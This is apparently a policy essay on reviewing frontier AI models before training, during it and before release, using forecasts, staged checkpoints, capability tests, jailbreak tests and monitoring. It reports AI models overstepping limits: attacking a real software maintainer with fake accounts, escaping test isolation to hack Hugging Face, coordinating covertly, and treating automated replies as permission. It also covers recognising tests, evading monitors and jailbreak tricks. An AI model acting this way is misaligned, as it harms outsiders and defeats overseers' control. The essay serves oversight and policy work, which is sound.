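Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He hadn't expected a score that high until around 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

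Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most of the panel. Three of his other forecasts stayed within his stated ranges, but the two that missed were far too low. He gave two main reasons for the misses. First, AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed that progress would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. Second, he had misread low scores. Under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

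Other forecasters did worse on mathematics. Todd cited a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median answer was that AI would not solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd pointed out that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

None of these forecasters had a developer's private data. They were predicting what the whole industry would achieve by a given date, which is harder than predicting the result of one run with a known recipe. Still, a developer has to rely on similar judgement for abilities that have no good scaling law, and the forecasters' largest errors were in the dangerous direction.

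The pace of progress can also change between one model and the next. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

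That can make forecasts based on compute and past trends too low. A developer that expected one year's worth of progress at the old rate would get two years' worth, and couldn't tell this from the compute estimate on its cover sheet. New small runs would help because they include the improvements the developer has already made to its recipe, though they can't include those that its engineers or models come up with after the filing.

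The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. Even at 1.4, a forecast for a year ahead would be almost five months behind.

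The acceleration surprised people who already expected very fast progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which Todd described as especially aggressive.

### What an uncertain forecast is still good for

A reviewer often needs only an upper bound on a model's capabilities, rather than an accurate forecast. If a model that succeeds at 10% of practice attacks needs the same protection as one that succeeds at 30%, the reviewer can decide how to guard the weights without knowing which to expect.

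A forecast is easiest to check when a developer wants to train a cheaper version of a model it has already tested, using the same data and methods, because the existing model gives a reasonable upper bound on what the new one can do. Frontier runs have no such predecessor, but a reviewer can use the developer's past forecasting errors to set a margin. If earlier models sometimes did as well as the developer's formula predicted for four times their compute, the reviewer could ask for a forecast at four times the planned compute and base the safety conditions on that. This would cover errors as large as the developer's past ones, but not a completely new kind of ability.

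Smaller sibling models also provide good evidence. Lourie and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that compute grows with the square of model size if parameters and data grow together, so a sibling with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data takes 1% as much compute to pre-train. In the example, that would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about five hours on the developer's 50,000 chips. Reviewers could give the sibling a scaled-down version of the planned reinforcement learning and test it for dangerous abilities before approving the large run.

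A bad result from the sibling would be more informative than a good one. If the sibling can do most steps of a cyberattack, the full model very probably will too. If the sibling fails, the full model might still succeed, because raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% makes completing an attack with many steps much more likely.

Wide uncertainty can also be a reason for stricter conditions. Suppose better security for the weights costs $10 million and makes theft 10 percentage points less likely. If there is a 20% chance that the model will be dangerous enough for its theft to cause $1 billion of harm, the security prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $20 million. It is worth buying even though the model will probably turn out not to need it. (These figures are invented, and in practice the harm would be the hardest one to estimate.)

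Basing the conditions on the top of the range would also discourage developers from filing very wide ranges, because they would have to pay for the security and testing that the top required.

### Deciding on a range

Suppose the reviewer is worried about models that can complete more than 20% of a set of practice attacks without help. The developer's forecast could fall in three places relative to this threshold.

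| Forecast success rate | Reasonable decision before training |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | Approve the whole run, with ordinary security and routine tests |
| 5% to 60% | Require security suited to 60% from the start, and approve the run only as far as the next checkpoint |
| 40% to 90% | Require the safeguards for a dangerous model before any training |

The middle row is probably the most common case for frontier runs. The reviewer has no good grounds for refusing the run, since the model may well turn out harmless, but approving all of it would rely on the weakest part of the forecast. A staged approval avoids this choice. The developer trains to a set checkpoint, tests the model, updates its forecast, and needs permission to continue. Milestone C is similar for weapons, because officials review early test results before they authorize limited production.

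Forecasts of reinforcement learning have mainly worked over about a doubling of compute, so one checkpoint per doubling seems a sensible starting point. In the example, reinforcement learning would take about 41 days after 21 days of pre-training. The developer could pause at the end of pre-training, then after about 5, 10 and 20 days of reinforcement learning, and use results from the run so far to forecast the next stretch.

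If all 50,000 chips stood idle for two days at each of the four stops, at $2 per chip-hour, the delay would cost about $19 million, or 13% of the $149 million chip cost for the whole run. The developer could save most of this by continuing to train during the tests, but the results would then apply to an earlier version of the model. Two extra days would add 40% to the first 5 days of reinforcement learning but only 10% to the first 20, so a full stop matters most early on.

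*Certified Safe* also suggests running small tests very often, larger ones less often, and the full set at regular intervals. The small tests could catch a sudden jump between two stops. For long tasks, they should measure individual steps, because the success rate for the whole task may stay near zero and then rise steeply with little warning.

Tests on an unfinished model can easily underestimate it. It may not have had any post-training, or the smaller training adjustments that developers normally make towards the end of a run, which lower the loss further. For a fair test, engineers should take a copy of the checkpoint, finish its training quickly, and give it the tools that a real user would have. *Certified Safe* similarly requires developers to fine-tune checkpoints, or bring out their abilities in other ways, before testing them.

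Suppose the developer forecasts that the model will complete 8% to 20% of the practice attacks after 10 days of reinforcement learning, but the model completes 31%. The forecast for the finished model then rises from 5–60% to 50–85%. Under *Certified Safe*, the board could pause the run if the board would probably not have authorized training given the new forecast. The reviewer would have required the safeguards for a dangerous model, so the developer should put them in place before continuing. If that took two weeks with every chip idle, it would cost about another $34 million, so the developer has a good reason to prepare the safeguards while the forecast is still uncertain.

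## Reviewing a finished model before release

Once training ends, reviewers can test what a model can do instead of relying on a forecast. A full pre-deployment review has six steps. Reviewers get access to the model, try to draw out its dangerous abilities, attack its safeguards, study how it behaves during ordinary work, examine the developer's argument that release is safe, and write a finding.

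One clear success in a test is usually enough to show that a model has an ability. Testing is a much less reliable way to show that a model lacks an ability, or that it will behave in use as it did in the tests.

### Getting access to the right versions

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements are voluntary, and Sexton warned in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that a developer can walk away at any time. Sexton also considered CAISI's $15 million budget too small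 for systematic testing.

Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards, which helps reviewers find out what the model can do. Before and after release, the developer usually adds several protections. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses separate programs called classifiers to screen requests and answers, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. If reviewers test only the finished product and it refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it could write one. A criminal who gets round the refusal or steals the weights may then be able to use an ability that the reviewers missed.

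Reviewers therefore need at least two versions of the model. They can measure ability on one with as few safeguards as possible, and test the safeguards on the exact version the developer plans to release. To study behaviour, they also need the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Customers often see only a summary.

### Drawing out dangerous abilities

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as refusing, lacking a tool or running out of time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that, in one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 filled its working memory before the planned end of 153 out of 200 runs. They thought longer tests might have produced higher rates of the behaviour they were looking for. Serious testers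 give the model its highest reasoning setting, good tools and many attempts, then read the failed runs to find out what went wrong.

The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a common browser's JavaScript engine, and wrote working attacks on both. For the browser attack, Irregular had switched off a layer of protection that a real attacker would still have to defeat.

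Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier, and Irregular concluded, with suitable care, that the abilities it had seen didn't extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Predicted difficulty is evidently a poor guide to which challenges a model can solve, so a reviewer shouldn't infer too much from a model's failure to solve any in the top tier.

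AISI tested the same model on a different hardened target, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run.

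The test conditions helped the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained, OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which might be long enough for an alert security team to notice the attack. The test therefore showed that the model can break into a well-protected network from a favourable starting point when no security team is watching, but not that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. The result was still serious enough for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

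Twelve successes in 12 runs put the model's success rate above about 78% in those conditions, with 95% confidence. If it had failed all 12, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%, which would be very useful to an attacker who can afford $168 a try.

Because it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, a developer can base its precautions on the abilities that tests fail to rule out. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, announcing before release that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's later result supported the Critical rating.

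Reviewers can also run out of difficult tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but it couldn't find one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

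### Attacking the safeguards

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that fails once will usually fail again, and one that works may keep working until the developer notices. It is probably more useful to measure how many hours a skilled team needs to find a reliable trick, and whether the developer detects the team before it finds one.

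Reviewers should attack all the protections together as well as one at a time. OpenAI, for example, looks for misuse across conversations and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk. Testing refusals alone would miss these layers and could underestimate the protection. Testing the layers together would also show whether they share a weakness, for instance if one way of disguising a request fools both the model and the classifier.

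Outside testing can lead directly to fixes. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could get past some of the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses, according to SecureWorld.

But a fixed list of old tricks gives little protection against new ones. In June 2026, another company found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government then issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide, as Sexton recounted. When reviewers spend two weeks looking for a jailbreak and find none, they have learned that finding one would take their team more than two weeks, but far more people will look once the model is public.

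### Studying the model's behaviour

Safeguard tests are designed for the case where a user wants to do harm. Behaviour tests, often called alignment evaluations, check whether a model given a legitimate request follows its instructions, tells the truth and stops when it should. OpenAI runs one such evaluation whose result can block a model even from internal use.

In July 2026, an AISI test unintentionally demonstrated the problem. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious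 code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Other developers' models also broke out of tests that summer.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character, so AISI's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether better information would have stopped the model. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added to it up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

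With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is a problem for any reviewer who hopes to assess a model by interviewing it, because this model's correct answers about harm were almost no guide to what it would do in the middle of a difficult task.

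Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Share with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
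| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates are partly due to limited ability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the main reason in their chains of thought was that the attack would be impractical. A more capable model with the same inclinations might therefore attack more often. The reasons in the chains of thought of Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were mostly better, such as that the attack would be harmful or was outside the task.

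Anthropic may have fixed the problem in its newer models, but those models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise the exercise as a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Better training and better recognition of tests would both produce low attack rates, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool outputs were fabricated, which was true. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack a real network. An earlier version of the experiment, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar rate of 29%. The paper also found that some of the flaws the model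 pointed out in the simulation did not exist. In one case, the model called a code fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the code had 64.

A model may also mistake real work for a test. OpenAI found statements reflecting this mistake in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that attacks whenever it believes the victim is imaginary will also attack real victims it mistakes for imaginary ones.

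The real internet connection that made the July exercise realistic also allowed the model to reach real people. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Simulations are much safer, but models can recognise them more easily.

### Judging the developer's argument

Reviewers can't run every test themselves, so they also have to judge whether the conclusion of the developer's case is true and whether the evidence supports it.

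METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had considered only the evidence in the report. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by later evidence, including its own tests.

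Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The section on misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that the developer did not intend, bases its argument on eight claims. Three of them are that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less widespread misalignment. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in the argument, such as that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

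In October, three METR researchers reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside, because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

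The models' limited ability is a fragile reason for reassurance. It depends on an upper limit to their abilities, which METR had been unable to establish by testing Mythos 5 in June. It will also stop holding as models improve, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If developers can't show that their training and safeguards work before the argument from limited ability fails, they will have no argument to replace it.

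More access can change a reviewer's opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic shared extensive additional data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

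### The Pentagon's seven fielding checks applied to a model

Each of the Pentagon's seven checks before fielding has some counterpart in the review of a finished model.

| Check before fielding | Counterpart for a general-purpose model | What a reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | People can approve, refuse or stop the model's risky actions | Run long tasks in which the model should ask first, and answer "no" |
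| Safety, security and monitoring | The developer protects the weights, and its safeguards and monitors work | Hire experts to attack them, and plant bad behaviour for the monitors to find |
| Realistic testing and rapid reprogramming | Tests resemble expected use, and the developer can correct a fault quickly | Compare tests with records of earlier use, and time the repair of a planted fault |
| AI principles | The developer follows its own safety framework | Compare test results with the framework's thresholds |
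| Full legal review | Lawyers examine the finished model and the plans for its release | Read their opinion, and check that it covers the version on offer |
| Training and doctrine | Users get adequate instructions and know what the model does badly | Ask ordinary users to predict when it will fail |
| Controls and displays | Users can understand permissions and logs, and switch functions off | Watch ordinary users try to stop a task halfway |

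The check on human judgement would have exposed a fault in GPT-6 Astra. Souly and colleagues found that in the ten scenarios where the model had misbehaved most, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No human was there to answer, so these requests gave only the appearance of human control. The test software always sent the same automatic message, telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

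When the researchers told the model explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attempts to deliver malicious code in those scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A developer could reasonably add such a sentence to its instructions for customers, which would be part of the AI equivalent of military doctrine, but it couldn't rely on every customer to use the sentence.

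Reviewers should test monitors on cases in which the model sounds entirely innocent, which are harder to catch than planted attacks with an obviously criminal explanation. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

AI developers can't rely on user training and doctrine as much as the Pentagon can. The Pentagon can require every soldier who launches a drone to complete a course, but a new customer can start using an AI app within a minute and may never read the instructions. The developer therefore has to build most of the protection into the product.

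### Realistic conditions for a model with countless uses

The hypothetical Army drone had a narrow mission, so its testers knew roughly which vehicles, weather and enemy tricks to include in the tests. A general-purpose model may help a child with homework, maintain a bank's software and work overnight as one of a hundred agents. Without a mission statement, its testers could count almost any conditions as "realistic".

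Even a crude list of a model's uses can be too long to test in full. Thirty kinds of work, ten languages, five sets of tools and four levels of supervision make 6,000 combinations, so a reviewer with time for 3,000 tests could try at most half of them.

One substitute for a mission statement is a sample of how people used the developer's previous model, with private details removed. Reviewers can give the new model the same tasks and look for common failures. But the sample won't include tasks that people only start giving to the new model because it is more capable, and those tasks will probably produce the most serious surprises.

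Reviewers can also choose situations where a failure would be serious, as AISI did with its 100 hacking exercises. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they had looked for one very specific kind of bad behaviour in a limited number of scenarios, and were very unlikely to have found every kind. For a narrower product, such as an assistant for hospital records, the developer can write something close to a military mission statement, and reviewers can test the model against it. This would be the best solution, but it isn't available for a general chatbot.

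Heavy use makes the problem worse. As with the drone's trials, even 3,000 tests without a failure leave a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, an army that launches 50 drones a year would expect one failure in 20 years, while a popular model, which people might use 10 million times a day, would fail 10,000 times a day.

This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But to lower the limit to one failure a day, reviewers would need 30 million tests without a failure. Those tests would also all have to resemble real use, and nobody can guarantee that they would.

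Targeted tests can be better than random sampling at finding rare but recognisable dangers. Suppose one use in 100,000 puts the model in a situation where it might attack an outsider, and it does so in 30% of those cases. At 10 million uses a day, this would cause about 30 attacks a day. A random sample of 3,000 uses would have only a 3% chance of including such a situation. If reviewers thought of the situation in advance and tested the model in it ten times, they would have a 97% chance of seeing an attack. They would still have to estimate separately how often the situation arises in real use.

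### What fits into a short review

METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days to evaluate it. It ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The government can ask for up to 30 days of access to some models under the June 2026 executive order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

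Neither period leaves time for many long tests. If each run like those on Zero Energy took six hours, reviewers testing around the clock for two weeks could fit 56 runs on one copy of the network, so they would need 54 copies to complete 3,000 runs. At $168 per run, that would cost about $504,000, or more than 3% of CAISI's annual budget. Reviewers can rent more computers, but it is harder to find enough specialists to read thousands of transcripts in that time.

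Reviewers can save time by building the tests and rehearsing them on the previous model before the new one is ready. They might also test late checkpoints during training, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. The forecast from the pre-training review would help them decide which tests to prepare.

### Writing the finding

A finding should give an official enough detail to judge how far to trust it, including who paid for the review and who could change the text. METR disclosed that its work on Mythos 5.1 was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But if developers can veto reviews, the public may never see the worst ones, so favourable published reviews would be weaker evidence than they look.

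Take the developer whose forecast rose to 50–85% of practice attacks during training. (These results are invented too.) The reviewers might report the following about its finished model:

- With safeguards off, the model completed 70 of 100 practice attacks on networks that nobody was defending.
- With all safeguards on, four specialists found a reliable jailbreak after 60 hours. The developer fixed it, and the specialists found no other in 60 more hours.
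- The model attacked no outsiders in 300 simulated tasks, but wrote in 240 of them that it might be in a test.
- The reviewers did not test the model in languages other than English, or with the payment tools that the developer plans to add.

An official could rely on the first result, which establishes a dangerous ability. The second gives a rough idea of how much effort a jailbreak takes, although a better team might need less. The third is weaker than it looks because the model suspected a test in 240 of the runs. Setting those aside leaves 60 clean runs, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 5%. Even that limit assumes the model had no unwritten suspicions in the remaining runs.

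The official can see from the last item which uses the finding doesn't cover. The developer could keep the payment tools switched off until somebody has tested them, much as the Army would need a new approval to use an approved weapon against a different kind of target.

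## Covering the time between the approvals and after release

A pre-deployment finding describes one version of a model, tested over a few days or weeks. By then the developer has usually had working versions for months. A thief could have stolen any of them, testers have run them with safeguards off, and employees may have used one in their work. After release, the developer keeps changing the model and the tools around it. The two approvals cover these periods only if reviewers attach conditions that stay in force after each approval.

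### Models that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task, on machines that it had tried to isolate from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

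About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, and had to leave much of that work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents had started leaving messages for one another during training in May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how extensive the messaging was. Engineers happened to wipe the agents' message board while rebuilding the affected service, and OpenAI then restarted the tests.

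After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems during hacking tests. It found a fourth in August, which dated from January. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. (In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, by contrast, staff had left the connection on deliberately.)

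The Claude models involved were Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6, and a research model Anthropic used only internally. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The research model stopped once it realized its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on.

### Whether either approval could have prevented this

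A pre-deployment review could not have prevented any of these incidents, because they happened during the kind of testing that such a review depends on. OpenAI's research model would never have reached a pre-deployment review.

A pre-training review would have had a better chance, though not by checking the isolation of OpenAI's test machines on paper. OpenAI had already tested that isolation, and the agents got through it by combining flaws nobody knew about. A reviewer who read a description of the isolation in the spring would very likely have been satisfied.

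A condition on monitoring would have been more useful. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A reviewer could have required monitoring of every test that gave models tools, even without knowing about any software flaws.

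A simpler check would probably have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's incidents. Just before each test, an engineer could have tried to reach an outside website from the test machine. Nobody could have done this months earlier, before the partner had set up the test, so a pre-training reviewer can only require the developer to make the check each time and keep a record.

The review would also have needed to cover reinforcement learning runs like those that produced OpenAI's research models. A rule that applied only to new pre-training runs could have missed these models.

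The Pentagon's directive doesn't require senior approval for tests either. But an army clears the range before test-firing a missile, and often has a way to destroy it if it strays. AI testing needs similar rules: an isolation check before each run, live monitoring, a named person who can stop the test, and a duty to report any unauthorized access quickly. The reporting duty might have helped OpenAI most, since about six weeks passed between the first internal observation and the attack.

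OpenAI has since adopted some of this. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

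### When internal use counts as fielding

Under the directive, a weapon counts as fielded once troops use it in real operations, even if it is a prototype and whether or not it has been sold. By the same test, a developer fields a model when its own staff start to rely on it, even if the developer calls it a research preview.

Internal use is now substantial. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company estimated, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Models already on sale may have done some of this work, but a company that depends this heavily on AI has a strong reason to start using each new model as soon as it can.

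One argument against counting internal use, that the company bears the risk itself, was more convincing when models only answered questions. A model that writes most of a company's code can introduce a flaw into software that millions of customers run, and one that does research can affect how the company trains the next model.

A better argument is that developers learn about a model by using it. If employees could not use a model until reviewers had finished, the reviewers would have less evidence and customers might be the first to discover its faults. A company could borrow the directive's exception for experiments and let a few dozen engineers try the model for a fixed period, on copies of the company's code, with a person checking the results before anyone relies on them. The trial has become operational use if switching the model off would disrupt ordinary work.

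A review before internal use could be narrower than one before release. Strangers won't be trying to jailbreak the model, so reviewers could concentrate on its behaviour, its access to company systems, and the monitors. They could also test the model on real tasks from past work inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test of GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, on 50,319 tasks taken from the company's internal coding traffic. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for more serious misbehaviour (0.083%), compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If employees gave it 100,000 such tasks a day, the same rate would produce about 83 flags, so the company could estimate how many alarms its staff must be ready to investigate.

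Counting internal use as fielding would not have stopped the July incidents, because those were tests even under the directive's definition. Developers need rules for testing as well as approval for internal use.

### OpenAI's rules and its handling of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers much of this gap on paper. It concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, and one at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat.

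If a model is rated High, OpenAI must secure it during development and have safeguards in place before release. If the High rating is for hacking, OpenAI also needs protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards have to achieve.

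*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified this. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might already have reached Critical. The company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

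| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused internal Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads on hold |
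| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It wrote a stricter standard and let work that met the standard continue. This fits the wording of the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards. OpenAI did pause some work, and said the pauses delayed its frontier research at great cost. But it wrote the standard itself, judged whether its own work met the standard, and released the model 27 days after the first announcement.

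The timing is the weaker part. The framework also requires stronger safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, yet the company based its August announcement on test results from the previous few days and on expert assessments. If a reviewer had set conditions before training, based on the top of the forecast range, the same protections might have been in place before the model existed.

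Those protections included encrypted checkpoints, which make theft harder, and an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before internal use. Employees then had restricted access for a period before OpenAI made Astra more widely available as a coding agent. This process is close to a fielding approval for internal use, except that OpenAI approves its own model.

Monitoring also has limits. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded. It was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Reviewers should therefore not rely on monitoring to make up for a poor result on behaviour.

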